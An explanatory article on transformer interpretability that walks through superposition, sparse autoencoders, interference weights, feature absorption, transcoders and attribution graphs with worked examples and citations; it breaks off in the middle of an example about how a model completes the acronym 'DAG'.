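# Making the connections between features in transformer models sparse and readable

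## Transformer layers, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer then gives, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which can number in the billions. Training sets these weights automatically, so a company can build and sell a model without knowing what procedure the model follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

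Much of the field's recent progress has come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. An SAE describes what the model represents at one point, but not how the features at one layer produce the features at the next, which is harder to explain.

### What the layers read and write

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, which is just a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then adds two things to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as

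r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the vector after layer i, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the attention layer and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is the output of the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on the sum after attention has added its part. This running total is the residual stream. No processing happens in the stream itself. It is the channel through which every component passes its results to later ones.

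Components access the stream through weight matrices. A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one vector into another. Each entry of the output is the dot product of one row with the input, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way, so a row works as a detector for one direction. The same multiplication can also be viewed column by column, with the output as a sum of the matrix's columns, each scaled by the corresponding entry of the input.

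An MLP needs both pictures. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, describe it as a collection of neurons, each with an activation

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x)

Here x is the residual stream vector after a rescaling step (layer normalization), wᵢ is row i of the MLP's first matrix, and σ is a nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero or close to it. The MLP then adds the sum of aᵢuᵢ over all neurons to the stream, where uᵢ is column i of its second matrix. Researchers say that neuron i reads the direction wᵢ and writes the direction uᵢ. MLPs typically hold about two thirds of a transformer's weights.

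An MLP processes each token position separately, and only attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, a head computes weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones. It applies a linear map to the residual stream at each of these positions and averages the results using the weights. It then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the current position's stream.

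After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Cross-entropy loss measures how good these probabilities are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that gave the right token a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11 on that token, and one that gave it 50% has a loss of 0.69. Training a language model consists largely of reducing this loss.

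### Superposition

The neuron is a natural first guess for the unit to study, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason. If an MLP had no nonlinearity, one could rotate the numbers between its two matrices in any way, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get the same output, so the individual numbers would have no particular meaning. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, such a rotation generally changes the output, which gives some reason to treat neurons as special. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so there is no reason to expect its individual entries to stand for anything.

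Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, only 1,000 directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, activating one feature looks like slightly activating others, which is called interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives a lower limit on this overlap. For any arrangement of ν unit vectors in m dimensions, some pair has a dot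 product of at least √((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))) in absolute value. For 32,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this limit is about 0.03, compared with 1 for two identical directions. This small amount of noise per pair is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement by itself. They trained a tiny network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions, then reconstruct the original five values with a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) at the end. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles, and the ReLU filtered out the small errors. They wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over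 to real networks. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence from real networks, having found strong superposition in four families of open language models. This is perhaps unsurprising, since over fifty thousand tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without it. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token exactly but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for a cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favors the polysemantic neuron.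 The researchers had tried training models with very sparse activations, and this was their explanation for why the neurons were still polysemantic.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions that don't line up with neurons, one can try to learn them from data. An SAE does this for the activation vectors at one place in a model, often the residual stream after some layer. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson et al., 2025) gives about 32,000 features as a typical size for a model dimension of 1,000. In the paper's experiments, 32 features are active on each token.

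The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used has two steps. The encoder turns the activation vector x into a list z of feature values:

z = TopK(E(x − b))

With the sizes above, E is a matrix of 32,000 rows, and b is a learned offset, roughly the activity that is there whatever the text. Each row of E gives its feature a score by dot product. The TopK rule then keeps the 32 largest scores and sets the other 31,968 to zero. The decoder goes back the other way:

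x̂ = Dz + b

D has 32,000 columns of 1,000 numbers each, and column i is the direction of feature i. So the reconstruction x̂ is the offset plus 32 directions, each scaled by its feature's value. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the real and rebuilt activations. The SAE isn't given a list of concepts, so people or other language models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is most active.

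Instead of a TopK rule, earlier SAEs had a second term in their loss, an L1 penalty equal to a constant times the sum of all feature values. This penalty pushed most of the values to zero, but it also reduced the values that ought to be large. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe this shrinkage in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The feature value that minimizes the two terms together is always a bit below the accurate value.

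The best-known features come from an SAE of the older kind. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

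One way to test how much the missing part matters is to replace x with x̂ in the model, run the remaining layers, and measure how the predictions change. Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence are two ways to measure this. KL divergence compares the modified model's probabilities directly with the original's and is zero only when they are identical. If the original gives "are" 90% and "is" 10%, and the modified model gives each 50%, the divergence is about 0.37. Average cross-entropy can barely move even when the predictions change, because the modified model may do worse on some tokens and better on others. The changes can't cancel this way in KL divergence, because it is never negative.

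Gao and colleagues ran the cross-entropy test with an SAE of 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. The SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale where 0% means as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means no damage. But zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well on this scale. A comparison based on training compute seems much more informative. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

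### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a model's units, together with the connections among them, that is supposed to carry out some behaviour. The units are called nodes and can be neurons, SAE features or whole attention heads. The connections are called edges.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the smallest known circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's task is to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP produces two signals at the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model predicts.

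To check a proposed circuit, researchers use ablation, which means removing a unit's contribution and watching what changes. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many texts, which is gentler, since a value of zero may be one that the unit never takes in normal use and can throw the later layers off. The usual test is to ablate everything *outside* the circuit. Arora and colleagues score the outcome as

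faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (model − nothing)

where each term is a measure of performance: with only the circuit running, with every node ablated, and with the full model. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole. They pair it with a second test, completeness, which ablates the circuit and leaves the rest running; if the circuit is really what the model relies on, performance should collapse. Both tests look at outputs. In its wider sense, faithfulness means that an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs, and a good score is evidence for that without settling it.

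In the same work, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons can be about as compact as those built from SAE features, which complicates the case against neurons. They tested subject-verb agreement, where a model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores. They argue that earlier comparisons used the MLP's output instead of its neuron activations, which gives circuits about a hundred times larger. Subject-verb agreement is an easy, formulaic task, so the result is little evidence that neurons are readable everywhere, but it does show that SAE features are not the only possible nodes.

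### Sparse activations, connections and weights

The word "sparse" has three meanings in this field. Activation sparsity, which an SAE provides, means that few features are active on any one token. Connection sparsity means that each feature depends on, and affects, only a few others. Weight sparsity means that most entries in the model's matrices are exactly zero.

Sparse activations, sparse weights and sparse connections between features are different properties, as a model with two dimensions shows. Suppose the direction (1, 1) represents "the text is French" and (1, −1) represents "the text is a question". On a French statement, only the first feature is active, so the activations are sparse regardless of what the next layer does. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), it maps (1, 1) to (4, 4) and (1, −1) to (2, −2). Each feature connects only to itself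 in the next layer, so the connections are sparse even though none of the weights is zero. A matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 2) has zeros for half its weights, but it maps (1, 1) to (4, 2), which is three times the French direction plus the question direction. The French feature now connects to both features, so the connections are denser even though the weights are sparser.

A zero weight guarantees that two nodes are unconnected only if those nodes are a row and a column of the weight matrix. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues define nodes this way, and an edge in their circuits is a nonzero weight. In their sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, while the limit on activations is much looser, allowing 1 in 4 to be nonzero.

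Connection sparsity is the kind of sparsity that matters for understanding a computation. Farnik and colleagues illustrate this with two Python functions, one with 5 arguments and one with 32,000. A programmer can work through the first, but the second would be nearly impossible to reason about, even if its arguments were well named. Using an SAE is like naming the arguments and ensuring that nearly all of them are zero on any one call. But which ones are zero changes from call to call, so understanding what the function does in general still requires considering all 32,000.

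## Why sparse features still leave dense connections

SAE training does not encourage sparse connections between features. The reconstruction loss compares the activations at one place in a model with the SAE's copy of them, and the TopK rule or L1 penalty limits how many features are active at that place. Neither depends on what the model does next, so training cannot favor features that the next layer keeps apart over features that it mixes together. To follow a computation, researchers need a second SAE further along, such as one at an MLP's output to go with one at its input. They normally train the two separately, and as Farnik and colleagues point out, this does nothing to keep the connections between them sparse.

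### Virtual weights

The simplest way to measure a connection between two features is to multiply what the earlier one writes by what the later one reads. Suppose feature j of the first SAE has decoder direction dⱼ and value zⱼ on some token, so that its share of the reconstruction is zⱼdⱼ. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so this vector is still part of the total when the second SAE reads it. Feature i of the second SAE has encoder row eᵢ, and the dot product

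Vᵢⱼ = eᵢ · dⱼ

is the virtual weight from j to i. Multiplied by zⱼ, it gives the amount that feature j adds directly to feature i's score. For all pairs at once, V = E′D, the later encoder times the earlier decoder. With 32,000 features at each end and 1,000 dimensions between them, E′ and D have 32 million entries each, while V has about a billion.

A virtual weight is the same on every text, which makes it attractive for describing a model in general, but it covers only the direct path through the residual stream. When the path runs through an MLP, the strength of the connection can depend on the text because the MLP is nonlinear. For example, if a neuron has activation ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are features that are either 0 or 1, switching on feature 1 raises the neuron from 0 to 1 when feature 2 is on and has no effect when feature 2 is off. The connection from feature 1 to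 the neuron's output therefore has strength 0 on some texts and 1 on others, so no single number describes it. The Jacobian gives the strength at one particular input, which is why Farnik and colleagues penalize the Jacobian instead of virtual weights. Attention heads cause a similar problem, because the positions they draw from change with the text.

### Three features in a plane

Even without an MLP or attention, virtual weights come out dense. Take a model with two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

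(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

Suppose the layer after them does nothing, and a second SAE reads the same three directions. The ideal table of connections would have each feature linked to itself and to nothing else. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, but with either of the others it is −½, so the virtual weights are

| | from feature 1 | from feature 2 | from feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
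| to feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| to feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| to feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Every feature touches every other, although the layer computes nothing.

How much harm this does depends on which features are active together. If only feature 1 is on, with value 1, the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and the second SAE recovers the right answer. If feature 2 is also on, with value 0.4, the scores become 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, so the ReLU sets feature 2's score to zero even though the feature is active. The unwanted connections can therefore change the result, even though one wouldn't want to call them part of the layer's function.

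More dimensions don't remove the problem. With 32,000 directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, and again a layer that does nothing, the ideal table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so all 32,000 rows are independent. A table that passes through 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 independent rows. The squares of the unwanted entries in a row therefore add up to at least 31 on average (32,000/1,000 − 1), compared with 1 for the diagonal entry. If that minimum is spread evenly, each unwanted entry has a size of about 0.03, and the sizes of all the unwanted entries in a row add up to nearly 1,000.

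These weak links form the long tail that makes connections between SAE features so hard to read. With 32 features active at a value of 1 each, the 31 others would shift a feature's score by about 0.17 if their effects had random signs, and by nearly 1 if the effects all had the same sign. Removing any one weak link therefore changes little, but removing all of them can change which features activate. In a layer that does compute something, some of the weak links also contribute to the computation.

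### Interference weights

Researchers at Anthropic call the unwanted entries interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that when two layers both hold features in superposition, the weights between those features must be in superposition too. Even a perfect dictionary of features would then have a noisy table of connections. The three researchers present the note as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

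The first experiment uses two copies of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features into fewer dimensions and then recovers them. If W is the compressing matrix, the virtual weights are WᵀW, and the network should ideally just copy each feature to itself. Both copies were trained with 100 features in 20 dimensions, but from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both, while the rest had unrelated values across the two copies, as one would expect of noise.

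Deleting small weights is not enough to remove interference, because some interference weights are as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues showed this in a harder toy model, whose target was a random sparse circuit with 128 features represented in 16 dimensions. They see the same overlap in a real one-layer model, in the weights leading from a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

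Because a weight's size doesn't reliably show whether it is interference, the note offers two other definitions. The first compares each weight with the value it would have in an ideal network that didn't need superposition. The second counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Both require too much computation to apply to every pair of features in a large model.

The second definition is practical to compute for a very small model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a wider, sparsely active substitute and multiplied out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the original model's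 parameter count.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict a final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the logits favors "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Whenever that weight has any effect, it makes the prediction worse. It survives because it rarely has much effect. The researchers measure this with a quantity they call effectiveness, an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

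effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(a)]

Here a is the vector of amounts the weight adds to the logits, Varₚ is the variance of those amounts under the model's predicted probabilities p, and E is the average over text. A large increase in a token's logit barely counts if other paths have already made that token very unlikely. By this measure, the "utions" weight was about a thousand times weaker than the most effective weights from "IN".

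Large virtual weights were only sometimes a good guide to when a feature is active. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But a feature active on newlines in computer code had its largest positive inputs from token positions, and these were nearly irrelevant because a second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, cancelled most of their variation. Looking at the largest weights one by one would have given the wrong account of when this feature is active.

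Deleting the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, for a model whose training loss ended near 3.33. Deleting 85% raised it by 0.07 but still left about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Cutting down to the model's original parameter count made its predictions much worse. A better filter would not help much, because nearly half of the weights in a random sample lowered the loss on average, though many of those contribute very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights carry 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% carry 99%. They conclude that the remaining density comes largely from the choice of features and a different set might give a sparser table.

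A filter that takes less computation ignores any connection between features that are never active together. The same researchers report that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, go unused in this way over millions of tokens. But if one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the filter discards a connection that matters.

### Splitting and absorption

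Interference would be a problem even with ideal features, and SAE features are not ideal. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, a broad feature such as "math" often breaks up into narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry", which is called feature splitting. Splitting can be harmless on its own. For example, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L", both of which are easy to understand.

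The more troublesome variety is feature absorption, in which a broad feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover because a narrower feature carries the same information. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the "starts with S" direction. On the word "short", ablating this feature affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the "starts with S" component and ablated only the rest.

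The sparsity objective produces this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. Two separate features would have values of 1 each, for a total L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the same vector with a value of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty, and under a TopK rule it frees a slot for another feature. The broad "starts with S" feature must then stay off, or the SAE would add that direction twice.

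Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a toy setting with four known features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the SAE merged the broader feature into the narrower one. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not get rid of it.

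Splitting features this way multiplies the connections between them. Suppose a later part of the model responds to animals in general. With a single "animal" feature, it would have one incoming connection. If the SAE has instead learned "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and several hundred more, each of their directions contains some of the general animal direction, so the later part has a connection from every one. Absorption also makes the list of connections misleading, since a feature labelled "animal" may exist but not activate on elephants. A larger dictionary usually reconstructs the activations more accurately, but it splits features more finely and so adds more connections. Decomposing a model's weights may reduce this problem, judging by a comparison in Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*.

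### Counting the same thing twice

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, has argued that including both "animal" and "elephant" in the dictionary cannot work in general, because an SAE has to write the activation vector as a sum.

Bushnaq imagines a model that knows a thousand animals and stores them in a space of only fifty dimensions, each standing for an attribute such as size or furriness. An elephant is then a particular combination of attributes. Some circuits look up facts about elephants and read the elephant direction. Others read only the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both kinds of direction matter to the computation. The activation vector x can be written either way:

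x = Σ (animal values × animal directions)
x = Σ (attribute values × attribute directions)

Each sum already equals x, so a dictionary that includes both at full strength gives 2x. If the dictionary includes only the animals, the size circuit has a thousand small incoming connections, and if it includes only the attributes, every elephant fact needs about fifty connections. Halving all the values makes the total equal x, but every circuit then has many small incoming connections. A circuit that reads the elephant direction gets half its input from "elephant" and half from the attributes, and a circuit that reads size gets half its input from the animals.

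Some readers objected that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the attributes are the model's real units and "elephant" is just a common combination of them. Bushnaq answered that the circuits reading the elephant direction exist whatever we call it, and that describing them through attributes makes them hard even to recognize. That seems right, but the case is a thought experiment, and its importance depends on how often trained models reuse the same space in two ways. Bushnaq guesses that they do so very often.

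### Readable features in random networks

The animal example shows the difference between patterns in a model's activations and the variables its computation uses. The Apollo Research post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which study one layer's activations in isolation are likely to find the patterns rather than the variables. Text has structure of its own, and some of it will show up in the activations whether or not the model uses it.

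The most striking evidence comes from models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia family of open language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomized versions of each. In the first, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

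They then used a language model to score the features. The model was given texts on which a feature was active and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used that explanation to judge whether the tokens highlighted in new examples matched the feature's activity. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, features from the random versions scored lower, which fits what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer.

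A random network can do this well because it still passes along which token it received. A feature active only on the word "table" is easy to explain and requires no learning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low, with most features tied to one or a few tokens.

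A random transformer has no learned procedure to discover, yet its SAE features pass the usual test. Passing that test therefore can't be evidence that a feature plays a part in a learned procedure, and finding readable features isn't enough to show that we understand the model. The experiment doesn't show that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and the researchers say that some features there do come from learned computation. Testing the connections may be more informative. When Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs to have sparse connections, the connections were much sparser for a trained model than for a random one.

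### What the reconstruction leaves out

There is also the part of the activations that an SAE fails to rebuild. If ε is the difference between the real vector x and the reconstruction x̂, then the direct input to a later feature i, apart from constant offsets and what the layers in between add, is

Σⱼ Vᵢⱼzⱼ + eᵢ · ε

The first term is a sum over named features, and the second, ε, is a contribution that has not been broken down into features but that later layers still use. When researchers ablate features to test a circuit, they often add ε back in to keep the model's outputs accurate, as Chanin and colleagues did, but any computation that depends on ε remains unexplained.

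The missing part is substantial. In 2025 Anthropic trained a dictionary of 30 million features to rebuild the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With an average of 235 features active per token, the normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. A dictionary of 10 million features for an 18-layer research model had an error of about 11.5%. These percentages don't directly measure the share of the computation that is missing, because a direction with little variance can strongly affect the output. The drop in performance can look much worse than the error, as with the GPT-4 SAE, which reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Errors can also build up when one reconstruction feeds the next, since each layer then starts from a slightly wrong input.

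### The case for starting from SAE features

Many researchers accept most of these criticisms and still think SAE features are a sensible place to begin. In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one defender pointed out that a layer's activations are a relatively simple space that contains everything the model needs for its prediction. Another argued that most of an SAE's value lies in giving people a readable vocabulary, even if the model divides things up differently. If the SAE has found "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", researchers can add the effects of the two features to get the effect of "red". They can also test whether the model uses a feature by changing its value and watching the output, which at least catches patterns the model doesn't use.

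The reply was that much of this would equally defend using raw neurons. Neurons represent the activations perfectly, and any feature is some combination of them, but nobody thinks that this makes the network readable. If one has to study the later computation to work out which combinations matter, then the understanding comes from that study. The reply also conceded that the post's argument was not conclusive, hence the "may" in its title.

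The defenders have a stronger case when the goal is to learn what a model represents. Knowing that a model has registered "red" and "square" is useful, and neurons rarely show this as clearly. Their case is weaker for connections. Adding up the effects of two red shapes is easy, but doing the same for a thousand animals brings back the long list of links that made the computation unreadable. The post described using information about the computation to find features as a more promising approach. It counted transcoders, which learn to copy what an MLP does to its input, as a step in that direction, though it expected the basic version to have similar problems.

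## Transcoders and attribution graphs

Researchers have built circuits from SAE features despite these problems. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) start with a task that the user chooses, such as preferring "are" to "is" after a plural subject, and look for the features that affect the model's performance on it. Ablating every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients. If a feature has a value of 2 and the task score rises by 0.3 per unit of that feature, removing it should lower the score by about 0.6. The same calculation between two features gives the strength of the edge connecting them. The circuit also includes error nodes, which represent the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

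A person could use these circuits to inspect the features behind a classifier's decisions and ablate those that seemed irrelevant to the task, which made the classifier generalize better. Marks and colleagues also automatically produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that no person had picked out.

However, a gradient only describes the model near one input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP and another feature after it. On one text, an experiment might show that the Polish feature activates the later one. On another, English surnames might activate it, and on a third, the Polish feature might be active while the later one stays off. Averaging over many texts gives a more general number but doesn't show which connections mattered on any one of them.

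### Replacing the MLP

Their solution is to replace the MLP with a transcoder, a wider network in which few units are active at once. It has the same form as an SAE:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)
TC(x) = Dz + c

Here x is the input to the MLP, z is the list of feature values, and b and c are learned offsets. Only the target is different. A transcoder tries to produce what the MLP would have produced from x, so its loss is

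‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the second term is the usual L1 penalty, with strength λ.

This takes the MLP's neurons out of the path between two features. A transcoder feature spans the MLP, because its encoder row reads the MLP's input and its decoder column writes to the MLP's output. Between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later one, the direct path is then just the residual stream. The earlier feature i adds

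zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the score of the later feature j. Only zᵢ depends on the text, because the dot product is a virtual weight. Longer paths pass through other transcoder features, and each step can be split up in the same way. Paths through an attention head have one more factor that depends on the text, namely how much attention the head pays to the earlier token.

The fixed part can be informative without running the model on any text. Multiplying a feature's encoder row by each token's embedding shows how strongly that token would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones.

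Transcoder features have to imitate a computation, while SAE features only copy activations, but a blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues did not find them harder to read. They examined 50 features of each kind from the same layer of a Pythia model and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a gap too small to favor either. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that a "skip transcoder", which adds a plain linear map from the MLP's input to its output, had more interpretable features than SAEs for the same loss in the model's performance. The linear map is dense, though, so whatever passes through it has not been split into features.

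### Letting one feature write to many layers

With a separate transcoder for each layer, circuits can become long and repetitive. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found a path of seven features in a row that all stood for Copenhagen on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". This probably happens because the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying information to stop later additions from obscuring it.

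The researchers, at Anthropic, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature values at layer k, the CLT's estimate of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

where Dₖₗ is the decoder from layer k to layer l. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

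λ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ)

In the penalty, aᵢ is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its decoder directions joined into one vector, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty approximately counts the active features.

On the Copenhagen prompt, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed the whole chain into features at layer 1. For one prompt about capitals, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

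### Building an attribution graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, because it used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token about half the time is a poor guide to what the original did on any particular prompt.

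Ameisen and colleagues get around this by building a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between the CLT's output and the true MLP output at each position, where each attention head attends, and the divisor in each normalization step. They then add the differences back in as error terms and treat the attention patterns and divisors as constants. The resulting model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

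Freezing these quantities makes every remaining connection linear. A feature's score is then the sum of its inputs' contributions, each of which is the input's value times a weight fixed for that prompt. If three earlier features have values of 2, 1 and 4, and their weights are 0.5, 1.5 and −0.25, they contribute 1, 1.5 and −1, for a total of 1.5. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the graph doesn't explain where the errors come from.

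Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so most of them have to go. The pruning method takes the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one. If A is the resulting table, the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ covers paths of three, and so on. By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This removes around nine in ten nodes and all but one in 500 edges.

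The sparsity of the pruned graph therefore depends on a threshold the researchers choose. For a prompt about a made-up "International Advanced Security Group", a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then to 0.58. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. Many pruned graphs are larger, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

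### From a prompt to "DAG"

One published graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The name is invented, so the model can't have memorized the acronym.

Three features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings or contexts. All three have positive edges to the same later features, and for this prompt they matter only because they indicate that the word starts with D. The researchers group them by hand into a "supernode" and do the same for other features with similar roles.

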